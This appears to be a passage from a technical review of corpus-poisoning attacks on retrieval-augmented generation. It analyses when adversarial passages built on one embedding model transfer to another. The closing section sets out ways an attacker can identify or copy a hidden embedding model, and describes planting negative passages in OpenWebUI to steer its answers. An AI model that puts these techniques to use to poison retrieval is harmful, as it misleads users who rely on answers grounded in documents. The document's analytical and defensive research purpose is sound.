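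Transfer from Contriever-ms to BGE-base is more informative. The fairest baseline is the text with 32 tokens optimised only for the language model, since it has the same length and layout. Over that baseline, optimising directly on BGE-base added about 25 percentage points, while optimising on Contriever-ms added 13 points with Llama 3 and 7 with Qwen2. Roughly half of the gain therefore transferred with Llama 3 and a quarter with Qwen2. These shares are imprecise because they come from 100 queries, but they are far above what HotFlip passages for queries of every kind achieved between unrelated models. The gain may have transferred because the search added more words on the subject, which would help under both encoders.

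The weighting in *Joint-GCG* may limit transfer. In the conference version, the weight on retrieval falls as the adversarial passage's similarity score rises further above that of the best genuine result. Once the passage scores well above that result on the source model, the search concentrates on the false answer rather than on adding similarity that could offset a drop on another model.

The transfer test between retrievers measured only retrieval. Answer success has a much lower baseline than retrieval. On MS MARCO, the unoptimised texts produced the chosen answer for 51% of queries with Contriever-ms and Llama 3, and for 31% with BGE-base and Llama 3. A high retrieval rate on the second retriever therefore doesn't imply a similar rate of false answers.

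### Topical words for a broad set of queries

An attacker who wants one passage to serve many queries cannot simply copy the question into it, but can still include words that matter to those queries. DIGA, the genetic algorithm of Wang and colleagues, does this by starting with words that have high TF-IDF scores, meaning they are frequent in some documents but rare in the collection as a whole. It then recombines and mutates candidate passages, replacing low-scoring words more often than high-scoring ones, and keeps the passages whose vectors are closest to the average query vector.

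DIGA's design relies on the observation that, for retrievers, shuffling a sentence's words hardly changes its similarity to the original, while deleting an important word changes it a lot. With 50-token passages on the medical collection NFCorpus, DIGA succeeded on 44.3% of queries when it started from high-scoring words and on 15.4% when it started from random ones.

Wang and colleagues built 50 passages on GTR-base for NFCorpus and tested them on two other encoders and BM25. They compared DIGA with HotFlip and Vec2Text, a trained model that generates text to match a given vector. The table gives ASR@20 in per cent.

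| Method | GTR-base (source) | ANCE | DPR-nq | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 71.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Vec2Text | 38.7 | 9.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| DIGA | 44.3 | 7.3 | 0.4 | 2.9 |

The HotFlip passages worked best on the source model and nowhere else, as expected of encoder-specific strings. DIGA kept about a sixth of its success on ANCE and almost none on DPR-nq. Its passages did appear in BM25's results, which Wang and colleagues attribute to important query words in the text. They call this transfer excellent, but 2.9% of NFCorpus's 323 test queries is only about nine.

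Even 7.3% is low for such a small collection. Fifty documents drawn at random from about 3,600 should include at least one of the top 20 results for about 24% of queries. DIGA's passages did much better than this on GTR-base but much worse on ANCE. Query words therefore gave the passages some reach beyond the source model, but perhaps less than 50 ordinary medical abstracts would have had.

### Fluent text and preserved wording

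An attacker can also start from fluent text and change only part of it. In *RefineRAG*, a language model first writes several false statements about a question, and a filter keeps those that mislead a second language model. The method then masks one content word at a time, uses BERT to suggest replacements that fit the sentence, and keeps the changes that most increase the text's similarity to the question, as measured by Contriever. It never replaces keywords from the question or the false answer. On Natural Questions, the longest sequence of question words that appears in the same order in the text, with gaps allowed, covers 55% of the question on average.

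The main transfer results are for final answers. With five texts per question on Natural Questions and Contriever as the retriever, the system gave the attacker's answer for 90% of questions when the language model was Llama 2 and 85% when it was Vicuna. With Contriever-ms as the retriever, the rates were 82% and 80%. The paper's text gives a maximum of 0.70 for transfer, which appears to refer to ANCE, since the paper's table lists higher values for Contriever-ms.

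The unrefined statements are a useful baseline, although *RefineRAG* tested them only on Contriever. Refinement raised the share of texts in Contriever's top five from 73% to 89%, but raised answer success with Llama 2 only from 86% to 90%. On MS MARCO, the same measures rose from 54% to 70% and from 75% to 83%. Most of the answer success therefore came from having a language model write a plausible false statement, and it is unclear whether refinement on Contriever adds anything on ANCE. Even the baseline depends slightly on an encoder, because the first stage selects statements partly by their similarity to the question.

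The attack by Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and colleagues doesn't need any queries. A small network slightly shifts the vectors that an encoder assigns to each token of a genuine document, and a second network turns the shifted vectors back into text. The training rewards vectors that stay close to the original document's and, up to a limit, penalises tokens that the two texts share. A successful attack produces nonsense text that ranks where the genuine document does.

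In tests of transfer from SimLM, these texts generally outperformed HotFlip texts. DPR and RankLLaMA, a reranker built on a large language model, were harder to attack than ColBERTv2 and the other reranker. These tests measured only ranking, and a text had to outrank just one relevant document to succeed.

In the researchers' own control, documents with 30% of their tokens replaced at random transferred best of all, although they were much less fluent than the output of the researchers' method. This makes it doubtful that the method's texts transfer better because they read more like natural language, as the researchers suspect. The table compares fluency and overlap with the genuine document on TREC DL 19. Lower perplexity means a language model finds the text more predictable, and higher BLEU means more overlap.

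| Method | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 30% random tokens | 1,638 | 0.35 |
| Shifted token vectors | 189 | 0.09 |
| HotFlip | 6,033 | 0.02 |

The methods rank in the same order by transfer as by overlap, but not as by fluency. Only three methods were compared, and the order did not hold on every collection, but preserved wording explains the results better than fluency does. The researchers reject the random-token method because it leaves too much of the document intact. That is reasonable for an attack meant to produce nonsense, but the intact text makes the method a good control for relevance.

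### Optimising against several models at once

An attacker who doesn't know the target model can optimise against several others and hope that what works on all of them also works on the target. Averaging their similarity scores should favour features that the models share. Consider two possible changes to a passage, with invented effects on its similarity to the query:

| Change | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
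|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits a quirk of A | +0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Makes the text more relevant | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |

A search on model A alone would make the first change, while a search on the average would make the second. Averaging over m models reduces an effect confined to one of them to 1/m of its size, but preserves an effect common to all of them in full. The search can still exploit one model's quirk if the effect is large enough, and models with a common ancestor may share quirks that an unrelated target lacks.

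*Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by training a small language model to write the adversarial texts. The training rewards a high average cosine similarity to the question under three encoders (BGE-small, MiniLM and Contriever). It also rewards texts that repeat the question's words, work for paraphrased questions, read fluently and lead a language model to the false answer. Each text has at most 40 tokens, and the attacker hides it in a longer document.

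Hu and colleagues trained one version on each encoder separately and one on all three. They compared how often the complete system gave the chosen false answer with six retrievers. The single-encoder versions improved mainly on the encoder they were trained with. The three-encoder version did better on all three training encoders and on three retrievers not used in training: E5-base, BM25 and a hybrid search engine. In a separate retrieval test, its texts appeared in the results almost every time with all six retrievers.

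This fits the averaging argument, but only E5-base tests it cleanly. BM25 is hardly an unknown retriever, because the reward for repeating question words uses the term-frequency part of BM25's formula. The hybrid engine may also benefit from matching words. E5-base is a stand-alone embedding model outside the training set, but it has the same BERT architecture as the three encoders in the ensemble. The comparison between one encoder and three also measured final answers, so it doesn't directly show how much of the improvement came from better retrieval.

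Texts trained without any reward for retrieval still had considerable success on BGE-small, one of the three known encoders. They reached the results for 66% of questions, compared with 100% for the full version, and their answer success with Llama 3 was 61%, compared with 88%. But when Hu and colleagues removed the reward for misleading the language model and kept the one for retrieval, only 5% of the texts reached the results. The components evidently interact in training, so removing one does not isolate its contribution, and the 66% and 61% figures are not a clean baseline. There is no comparable figure for E5-base, where it would matter most.

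Training on paraphrases may also help transfer. On a set of Harry Potter questions, the full version of the attack produced the chosen answer 88% of the time with the exact questions, and rewording them lowered this by only 7%. Competing attacks, including PoisonedRAG, lost 40% to 50%. A text that works for several wordings of a question cannot depend too heavily on one exact match, so it might also depend less on one encoder. Hu and colleagues did not test this separately.

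### Input word vectors instead of the final layer

An attacker with only one surrogate can still choose which part of it to optimise against. Attackers usually choose the final layer, which produces the vector used for retrieval. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Someone Hid It!* that the vectors at the very start of the network worked better. But unlike the other attacks, theirs aims to stop retrievers from finding a genuine document, by adding ten tokens to it.

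The attacker knows neither the user's query nor the target model, so a language model generates several likely queries from the document. The attack repeatedly changes the added tokens to make the document less similar to these queries, then changes the queries to make them more similar to the document. The second step makes the task harder, so that the added tokens have to work against more than the original queries.

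In the version that uses input word vectors, the similarity between document and query is the average over all pairs of their tokens:

(1/LM) Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here x₁ to x_L are the document's word vectors and y₁ to y_M are the query's. Each added token contributes a term to the sum that does not depend on the document's other tokens. The search therefore cannot exploit the way later layers combine tokens, where much of the behaviour specific to an encoder could arise. In effect, it looks for words unlike those in the queries. The word vectors still come from one model, but this objective is closer to ordinary word meaning than the final layer's output is.

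The surrogate was Qwen1.5 with 4 billion parameters. The table shows Recall@50, the percentage of relevant documents that appear in the top 50 results, averaged over four subject collections. Lower figures mean a more successful attack.

| Target model | No attack | Final layer | Input word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 7B | 44.2 | 43.4 | 37.5 |
| Jina v3 | 43.4 | 41.9 | 40.8 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 41.9 | 40.2 | 39.9 |

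Input word vectors gave a clear advantage only on Qwen1.5 7B, a larger model from the surrogate's own series. On Jina's and Google's models, the advantage was about one percentage point or less. *Someone Hid It!* attributes most of the attack's effectiveness to the alternating search rather than the word vectors. But on Qwen1.5 7B, the alternating search on the final layer lowered recall by less than one point, and switching to word vectors lowered it by another six.

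Across the seven retrievers in the main tests, the attack lowered Recall@50 by 0.4 to 6.7 points. The drop was smallest for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedding model, so belonging to a later generation of the surrogate's series did not make a model vulnerable.

For comparison, the researchers gave a language model the real query and prompted it to write words that would hide the document. These unoptimised additions had the opposite effect, raising Recall@50 by 2 to 5 points on all seven retrievers. The researchers suspect that the language model wrote words related to the query despite the prompt. If so, topical text transferred to every model without optimisation. A control with ten arbitrary words would be more useful for judging the attack, since any unrelated addition might dilute a document's vector.

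It is uncertain whether input word vectors would also help to promote a passage. An attacker can hide a document by moving its vector in almost any direction away from the queries, but promoting one requires moving its vector towards them and past the competing documents. In a small test with the attack reversed, the share of queries that retrieved a randomly chosen economics document in the top 50 (Recall@50) rose from 0.2% to only 0.6%. The test did not compare word vectors with the final layer.

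## Why transfer fails or succeeds

Relevant wording explains many successful transfers, but not why the optimised part of a passage so often fails on a second encoder. That encoder may use different coordinates, arrange its tokens differently, split the text in other places or give the passage a shorter vector. It may also handle strange text differently in general. These causes would produce different patterns of success and failure, so the existing results can rule some of them out.

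### Different coordinates

Two separately trained encoders give the same text different vectors, which looks like an obvious reason for failure. But suppose encoder B differs from encoder A only by a rotation. B multiplies every vector that A would produce by the same matrix Q, which turns vectors without changing their lengths (QᵀQ is the identity matrix). The similarity of a query q and a passage p under B is then

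(Qq) · (Qp) = qᵀQᵀQp = q · p.

The lengths stay the same, so the cosine does too. B therefore ranks every text as A does, and every adversarial passage transfers perfectly.

For example, suppose encoder A maps a query to (1, 0) and a passage to (0.8, 0.6), and encoder B maps them to the same vectors rotated by 90 degrees, (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The similarity between the query and the passage is 0.8 under either encoder. It changes only if A's query vector is compared with B's passage vector, which gives −0.6. That comparison never happens when an attacker inserts text, because the target system itself encodes both the query and the passage.

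Rotations of this kind arise naturally. In *When Embedding Models Meet*, Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) point out that training losses usually depend only on distances or dot products, so training does not favor one orientation over another. When they encoded documents with one of seven public embedding models and queries with another, retrieval failed almost completely. They then learned a single matrix Q for each pair of models from 10,000 documents. Applying Q to the query vectors made retrieval across models feasible, which means that much of the apparent difference between the models was in their orientation.

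Maystre and colleagues also prove that if two models' dot products nearly agree, some rotation brings their vectors close together. If the vectors have unit length and D dimensions, and the two models' dot products differ by a root mean square of δ, the average squared distance after the best rotation is at most √(2D) · δ. With D = 768 and δ = 0.01, this limit is 0.39, so the aligned vectors have an average cosine of at least 0.80. With δ = 0.05, the limit is 1.96, which only guarantees an average cosine of at least 0.02. The distances they measured were well below the limit.

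Transfer therefore fails only if the two encoders assign different similarities to the same pairs of texts; different coordinates alone are not enough. The experiments with Q used genuine documents, so they do not show how much these similarities differ for adversarial passages.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on internal vectors

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) use a similar argument in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* to explain why some attacks transfer between models and others do not. They consider two networks that produce the same output for every input but use different internal vectors. The first computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the internal vector for input x and w is a fixed vector of weights. The second uses the internal vector Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix, so Q cancels out of the output.

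If an attacker changes the input, both networks respond identically and the attack transfers perfectly. If the attacker adds a vector d directly to the internal vector, the first output changes by w · d and the second by w · (Qd). These changes are equal only if Q preserves the relevant direction. For a random rotation, the best attack on the first network has an average effect of zero on the second and is equally likely to push the output in either direction. With internal vectors of 768 numbers, the typical size of the effect is about 1/√768, or 3.6%, of the original.

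Their experiments fit this distinction. They trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture and data but different random seeds. Noise added to the images fooled the other classifiers about as often as the attacked ones, or slightly less, while noise added to the internal layers rarely transferred. Attacks that placed 80 learned vectors in front of a language model's input also failed on separately developed models, but they worked across 13 versions of one Llama 3 model that differed only in fine-tuning. The internal vectors for the same text had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 between those versions, compared with less than 0.05 between independent models.

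An adversarial passage attacks the model's input. HotFlip uses the source model's internal vectors to find the passage, but the attacker inserts only the finished text, which the target model encodes from scratch. The attack would target internal vectors only if the attacker could write a vector directly into the search index.

The theory therefore predicts that a passage will transfer perfectly between encoders that compute the same similarities. Since HotFlip passages mostly fail to transfer, real encoders must compute different similarities for them. This shows that attacking the input is not enough for transfer. It is consistent with the proof, which assumes identical outputs. When Gupta and colleagues optimised a string of text against two vision-language models and tried it on 14 others, the success rate of a single attack could range from 0% to 100%. They acknowledge that real networks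 may differ by more than a rotation.

### Token vectors

Li and colleagues suspect that HotFlip passages fail on other models because the models' token vectors differ. The source model's token table certainly affects the result, since HotFlip uses it to shortlist replacements. But a rotation is harmless here as well. If a model stores Qe instead of each token vector e, and its first layer reverses the rotation, the gradient g becomes Qg. The score that HotFlip uses for the shortlist does not change:

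(Qe) · (Qg) = e · g.

Given the same starting text and random choices, the search would make the same replacements on both models. Li and colleagues' explanation can therefore be correct only if the tokens' relative positions differ between the two tables.

Separately trained models differ in which tokens they place close together. *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (2026) compared text models trained on the same data in the same order but from different random starting weights. For each token, it took the ten nearest tokens in each of two models and divided the number they shared by the number of distinct tokens across both lists. The average was 0.54, which corresponds to about seven shared neighbours out of ten.

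However, many of the retrievers in the transfer tests did not learn their token tables separately. Contriever and both DPR models started from the same BERT network, including its table. Unless later training changed the table drastically, most tokens should still have similar neighbours in all three models. Yet HotFlip passages hardly ever transferred among them. Li and colleagues did not measure how much the tables had changed, so their explanation remains possible for models with separate origins. It is unlikely to be the main reason transfer failed among the models that started from BERT.

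### Agreement on ordinary text

The evidence suggests that encoders arrange texts in broadly similar ways but differ much more on which few are closest to a query. If they differed widely even on ordinary passages, that would be enough to explain why adversarial passages fail to transfer.

*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) measured the broad arrangement of texts in five language models, none of them retrievers. For each model, it calculated the distances between all the excerpts in each of two sets of 160 prose excerpts. At the final layer, the average rank correlation between two models' distances was 0.64 on one set and 0.65 on the other. The nearest neighbour was the same in both models for 32% and 41% of excerpts, compared with 0.6% by chance. The correlations were higher at the token-vector layer, 0.90 and 0.93. According to the paper, this is expected because excerpts that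 share many words are close together in any model, but the result does not support the idea that models differ mainly in their token vectors.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2024) compared embedding models by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two models arrange a whole set of texts, and by how much their top ten retrieval results overlapped. Models with high CKA often shared few of these results. SFR-Embedding-Mistral was the model most similar to OpenAI's embedding models, but on the larger collections it shared few top results with them.

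A genuine passage in one encoder's top ten may be missing from another's. The share of genuine top-ten passages that stay in the top ten under a second encoder would be a useful baseline for transfer. A 40% transfer rate for adversarial passages, though far from perfect, might match the rate for genuine passages.

A simplified calculation shows why moderate disagreement between encoders matters so much near the top of a ranking. If the scores of 2.7 million passages for one query are normally distributed under both encoders, a passage must score about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean to reach the top 20. If an attacker finds a passage that scores 5 standard deviations above the mean on the source model, it would rank at or near first place there. Its expected score on the target model is 5r standard deviations above the mean, where r is the correlation between the two encoders' scores.

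| Correlation between encoders (r) | Expected score on the target, in standard deviations | Chance of reaching the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 65% |
| 0.64 | 3.2 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.03% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0007% |

Real scores do not follow a normal distribution exactly, and the correlation of 0.64 comes from distances between prose excerpts rather than retrieval scores. But the calculation illustrates a general problem for the attacker, whose search selects a passage for its high score on one model even though part of that score is specific to that model. Transfer also depends on the correlation for the kind of text the search considers, which may be much lower than for prose.

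### Text unlike the training data

Contrastive training does little to constrain how an encoder embeds strings of unrelated word fragments, such as the passages HotFlip produces. Two encoders can therefore learn nearly the same similarities for ordinary language and still embed a HotFlip passage very differently. If this explanation is right, encoders should agree less as text becomes less like their training data, and passages made of relevant words should transfer better than those made of arbitrary fragments.

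Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence for the first prediction in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They trained a network called vec2vec to translate one encoder's vectors into another's without showing it the same text embedded by both encoders. The training text came from Natural Questions, which uses Wikipedia. They tested each translated vector by checking whether the closest of thousands of vectors from the target encoder belonged to the same text. The table shows the percentage of cases where it did for some of the encoder pairs.

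| Translation | Base networks | Wikipedia text | Tweets | Patient records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella | BERT, BERT | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GTE to E5 | BERT, BERT | 99 | 91 | 54 |
| Granite to GTR | RoBERTa, T5 | 99 | 99 | 60 |
| Granite to GTE | RoBERTa, BERT | 95 | 95 | 8 |
| GTR to E5 | T5, BERT | 84 | 53 | 1 |

The encoders arrange Wikipedia text similarly enough for vec2vec to match it almost perfectly, but for most encoder pairs it does much worse on patient records. Vec2vec was not trained on vectors of patient records, so the encoders may still arrange these records similarly in ways it did not learn. The perfect result for GTE and Stella does not settle this, because those two already share part of their coordinate system. On Wikipedia text, their untranslated vectors for the same text had an average cosine similarity of 0.56, which was enough to match every text correctly.

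Patient records are also ordinary language, unlike most HotFlip passages. For a more extreme comparison, the genomics study found that models trained on DNA, where the next symbol is much harder to predict than in text, disagreed with each other more than models trained on text did, both in their predictions and in their token vectors. When data are harder to predict, a model's random starting weights seem to have more influence on what it learns. They could also have more influence on how an encoder represents a string unlike anything in its training data, though the DNA models disagreed on the kind of data they were trained on, not on unfamiliar input.

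The prediction about relevant words fits the transfer results better than any other explanation. HotFlip passages aimed at queries of every kind almost never transferred, whereas texts aimed at a single query, which can contain many of its words, often did. Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked E5 and Contriever-ms separately for the same question about the horse of Hopalong Cassidy, a fictional cowboy. Both optimised strings contain the words "cassidy", "horse" and "name", but most of their other words differ. Any encoder should associate the shared words with the question, while the rest may help only on one model. This is a single example, and neither passage was tested on the other model.

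Researchers could test the explanation by comparing how strongly two encoders' scores correlate on genuine passages, shuffled passages, random tokens and adversarial passages. If the explanation is right, the correlation should be highest for genuine passages and very low for adversarial ones. A low correlation on adversarial passages alone would not confirm the explanation, because the search selects them for unusually high scores on one model. The random tokens would show how strongly the scores correlate on strange text that has not been optimised.

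### Tokenizers

Once the attacker has inserted a passage as text, a tokenizer may not recover the token sequence that HotFlip optimised. Ben-Tov and Sharif give an example with BERT's tokenizer, in which "##" marks a fragment that continues a word:

- The search chooses "di", "##se", "##rc" and "##itia".
- As text, these become "disercitia".
- The tokenizer splits this into "di", "##ser", "##cit" and "##ia".

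The letters are the same, but three of the four tokens have changed, so the encoder produces a different vector from the one the attacker optimised. No text tokenises to the original sequence. GASLITE discards such sequences, which raised its success rate by about 10 percentage points in Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests.

Special tokens cause a related problem. Many vocabularies include markers for padding or for a hidden word, and HotFlip often puts these in its passages. A system may treat such a marker in a document as ordinary characters, which again changes the tokens. GASLITE therefore never uses special tokens.

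These problems can spoil a passage even on its source model. A target model with a different vocabulary adds another problem, because it may split the text differently even if the source model's tokenizer recovers the original tokens. Common words should be affected least, since many vocabularies store them as single tokens, while joined fragments are likely to be split in new places. If tokenizer differences were the main cause of failure, passages should transfer well between models with the same tokenizer and badly between models with different ones.

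Tokenizer differences alone do not explain which passages transfer. A shared tokenizer did not help passages transfer from Contriever to DPR, while Chang and colleagues' single-query fragments transferred well from Contriever-ms to Qwen3 models, which use a different tokenizer. A change of tokenizer may well damage strings of joined fragments, however.

### Vector length

Because the dot product grows with vector length, a long passage vector can make up for a poor match in direction. When Li and colleagues attacked the ArguAna collection without using any queries, Contriever gave their adversarial passages an average length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for normal passages. At those lengths, an adversarial passage has the same score as a normal one when

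cos(adversarial) = (1.69 / 8.51) × cos(normal) ≈ 0.2 × cos(normal).

When a system ranks by dot product, an adversarial passage whose vector is five times as long as a normal passage's can get the same score with one-fifth the cosine similarity to the query. If the normal passage has a cosine of 0.80, the adversarial passage needs only 0.16. Its vector can point 81 degrees away from the query's, compared with 37 degrees for the normal passage. If the system ranks by cosine similarity instead, the adversarial passage scores far lower, at 0.16 against 0.80.

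The advantage of longer embeddings may also disappear on another dot-product model. On Dragon+, even the embeddings of passages built for that model had an average length of 70.87, only 8% more than the 65.65 of normal passages. At that length, a passage would need a cosine of 0.74 to score as high as a normal passage with a cosine of 0.80.

Vector length also matters for passages that target a single query. Under Contriever-ms, Ben-Tov and Sharif's passage about the cowboy's horse scored 4.29, while the best genuine passage scored 1.97. The query's dot product with itself was 2.36, so its vector is √2.36, or about 1.5, long. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, the adversarial passage's vector must be at least 2.8 long. Under cosine similarity, no passage could score higher than an exact copy of the query.

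Ben-Tov and Sharif also added a penalty for long vectors to GASLITE and removed any passage whose vector was longer than that of every genuine passage. With these restrictions, ten passages about one concept reached the top ten for 9.6% of queries under Contriever-ms, compared with 99.9% without them. They expect better optimisation could raise the 9.6%, but the gap suggests that most of the original success depended on vector length.

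Long vectors explain why near-perfect attack success on Contriever is a poor predictor of success on other models. They cannot explain why passages optimized against a cosine-based model such as BGE-M3 fail to transfer, because cosine similarity ignores vector length.

### Concentrated embedding spaces

Some encoders place most texts in a narrow range of directions, a property known as anisotropy. If 768-dimensional vectors were spread evenly over all directions, the cosine between two random ones would typically be within about 0.04 of zero. Under E5, the cosine between two random texts is much higher. When queries lie close together, a single passage can be near many of them, so these encoders should be easier to attack.

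Ben-Tov and Sharif found that single-passage attacks tended to work better on models whose vectors are more concentrated, though they do not report a correlation coefficient. E5, for example, was consistently easier to attack than MiniLM, whose vectors are more evenly spread. Ben-Tov and Sharif leave open whether concentration causes the vulnerability.

*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* measured concentration as the average cosine similarity of 100,000 random pairs of passages. On MS MARCO, this correlated at 0.91 with the success of HotFlip attacks. The comparison covered only seven models, because it excluded Contriever-ms, whose long vectors would have distorted the result. The attack reached 6% to 10% of queries on three of the models and less than 1% on the other four, so the high correlation mostly reflects a difference between two small groups.

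Other model properties were less informative. IsoScore, which measures how evenly an encoder uses the dimensions of its embedding space, correlated with attack success at 0.65 on Natural Questions, 0.62 on HotpotQA and 0.14 on MS MARCO, but none of these correlations was statistically significant. The average spectral norm of a model's weight matrices, a rough measure of how strongly its layers can amplify a change in their input, had correlations of 0.01, −0.04 and 0.39 on the same datasets.

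To reduce the concentration directly, the study also fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3 embedding model with a penalty on similar document vectors. This lowered the average cosine on FiQA from 0.80 to 0.14 without affecting retrieval quality, but the model did not become consistently more robust to misspelled or reworded queries. The study does not report a new poisoning test, so it is unknown whether spreading out the vectors makes a model harder to attack.

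Even if concentration makes a model vulnerable, it doesn't necessarily make passages transfer. A model is vulnerable if an attacker with access to it can find a text that works on it, while transfer requires a text chosen for another model to work on it too. Contriever-ms was by far the easiest of the eight models to attack directly, but passages built on the other seven almost never worked on it. There may be many texts that exploit Contriever-ms, but a search on another model isn't directed toward them.

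A target encoder with concentrated embeddings also gives genuine passages high similarity scores, so a transferred passage does not rise in rank if every score increases by the same amount. It would have an advantage only if its vector were unusually close to many queries under both encoders. Ben-Tov and Sharif note that their attack seeks hubs, which are vectors unusually close to many queries, but they do not test whether a text that is a hub for one encoder is also a hub for another.

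### Training data, architecture and size

Separate training runs can produce models that share weaknesses. Gupta and colleagues' ten image classifiers shared data and architecture but no trained weights, and attacks on the images still transferred well between them. The experiment did not vary data and architecture separately, so it cannot show which mattered more. Text encoders may behave differently, since an image classifier chooses among a few labels while a retriever ranks millions of passages.

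Attacks seem to transfer better between language models that share a base. Gupta and colleagues tested vision-language models and found some sign that text attacks worked better on models with the same underlying language model, while sharing the image component made little or no difference. Their Llama 3 versions also remained closely aligned after up to 800 steps of fine-tuning on different datasets. This supports the suspicion that a lightly fine-tuned encoder would remain vulnerable to passages built on its parent, although nobody has tested this with adversarial passages.

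Encoders with the same architecture can still produce dissimilar vectors. On patient records, vec2vec translated from Granite to GTR slightly more accurately than from GTE to E5, although only GTE and E5 share a BERT base. But GTE and Stella vectors already matched without translation. Testing adversarial passages made for one of GTE, Stella and E5 on the other two would show whether encoders that partly share a coordinate system also share weaknesses.

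Evidence on model size mostly concerns vulnerability. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, HotFlip's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 25.1% on the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 11.0% on the 8-billion-parameter one. The trend was similar on MS MARCO, but on Natural Questions the 4-billion-parameter model was slightly more resistant than the largest. A stronger optimiser can still succeed against LLM-based retrievers. With ten GASLITE passages per concept, Ben-Tov and Sharif reached 43% of queries on the smallest Qwen3 model and 20% on the 1.5-billion-parameter Stella model. They believe adapting the method to larger models could raise those rates.

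So far, HotFlip passages for queries of every kind have transferred no better between retrievers built on large language models than between BERT-sized ones, though many of those passages were also weak on their own source models. Larger models might still be better sources and targets for transfer. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Jha and colleagues build on, conjectures that models converge on the same representation of the world as they grow. If encoders converged on the same similarities for every kind of text, adversarial passages would transfer between them perfectly. But encoders could converge on ordinary language while their similarities for strange strings remained as unpredictable as before.

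## What weak transfer means for an attacker who cannot see the model

Broad adversarial passages almost never work on an unrelated embedding model, so it is tempting to conclude that a system is safe as long as attackers cannot see its model. This conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The attacker does not know which embedding model the system uses.
2. The attacker cannot score text with that model.
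3. The attacker cannot build a good stand-in for it.
4. The attacker needs passages that rank highly for many kinds of query.

If all four premises hold, the attacker can only build broad passages on another model and hope they transfer. But each premise rules out a stronger attack that depends much less on transfer, or not at all, and for many systems at least one premise is false.

### Finding out which model a system uses

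Operators often keep the embedding model that comes with their software. Many of these defaults are open models, so an attacker who guesses the right one can download its weights. Ben-Tov and Sharif report that by February 2025, MiniLM had more than 300 million downloads on Hugging Face and more than 70,000 appearances in GitHub projects.

They tried this on OpenWebUI, a chat application in which a language model answers questions from documents the user uploads. Its default embedding model was MiniLM. They uploaded the seven Harry Potter books, with ten adversarial passages at random positions in the first one. They reused the passages unchanged from their earlier experiments, where they had optimised them on MiniLM for MS MARCO queries about Harry Potter. Each contained a negative description of the character. OpenWebUI then split the books into chunks, and many of the passages ended up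 in a chunk with ordinary text.

For 13 of the 20 test questions (65%), at least one adversarial passage was among the three chunks that OpenWebUI passed to the language model. With the negative description alone, this happened for one question (5%). The answers turned negative for seven questions (35%) with the adversarial passages and for none with the description alone. These rates are rough because there were only 20 questions. Ben-Tov and Sharif only had to target the right embedding model. They had not adapted the passages to the books, the questions or the way the software splits text.

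A less common model is harder to guess, but a system that shows its sources can reveal which model it uses. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) describes an attacker who has a copy of a public collection and a list of candidate models. The attacker asks the system a question, runs the same question with each candidate, and rules out every candidate that retrieves different documents.

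The test covered 13 open models and about 7,400 MS MARCO passages. When the system returned three documents, 1,249 of 7,433 generated questions could each rule out all the wrong candidate models. With five documents, 4,547 could. An attacker who picked questions at random usually needed only a few. The counts were even higher with a reranker, but they are harder to interpret because a reranker would also make the system's results differ from those of the right model run without one.

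The method needs a collection that the attacker can copy and a list that includes the right model. Neither condition holds for a company that searches private files with its own fine-tuned encoder.

### Scoring text with a hidden model

An attacker who knows which commercial embedding service a system uses can open an account and optimise a text on the same model. Chang and colleagues put the cost at about $0.21 per targeted query for OpenAI's or Voyage's model and at most $0.76 for Alibaba's text-embedding-v4. Texts for 1,000 queries would therefore cost about $210 on OpenAI's model. An attacker who didn't know which of the three services a system used could make one text for each service, for about $1.18 per query in total.

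These costs are low enough that weak transfer hardly matters for a system built on a popular service. Providers might notice the many similar requests from such a search, but Chang and colleagues completed their search on the live services.

An operator can avoid this by running a private model, but an attacker can still tell from a question-answering system's answers whether an inserted text has worked. *RIPRAG* (Xi, Lv and colleagues, 2026) used this feedback to train a small language model to write adversarial texts. One of its target systems combined the rankings of two encoders, Qwen3 0.6B and BGE-M3, and then applied a reranker. With one inserted text per question, this system gave the attacker's answer for 49% to 100% of questions, depending on the collection and on the language model that wrote the answers. Since the measure counts final answers, it doesn't show how much of the success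 came from better retrieval.

The attacker has to insert many trial documents and question the system about them. Xi and colleagues acknowledge that rate limits, detection or strict moderation of new documents could make this impractical. Money is a smaller obstacle, since they report fees of about $0.70 per instance for one of the language models.

### Building a stand-in

An attacker who can query a system but not see its model can train a copy on the system's responses and optimise passages on the copy. Papernot and colleagues trained such copies of commercial classifiers. An embedding service that returns vectors reveals more about its model than a search page that returns only a ranked list, so its model should be easier to copy.

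In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) trained BERT-based imitations of an OpenAI and a Cohere embedding model for under $300. The table gives average nDCG@10 on the BEIR collections, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Commercial model | Original | Copy based on BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | 52.8 | 47.1 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 52.5 | 46.7 |

Each copy kept about 89% of the original's retrieval quality. Tamber and colleagues mention search manipulation as a possible use of such copies but did not test it. A copy that retrieves well may still be a poor stand-in for the original in an attack. They trained their copies on ordinary queries and web passages, so the copies may not embed HotFlip strings the way the original does.

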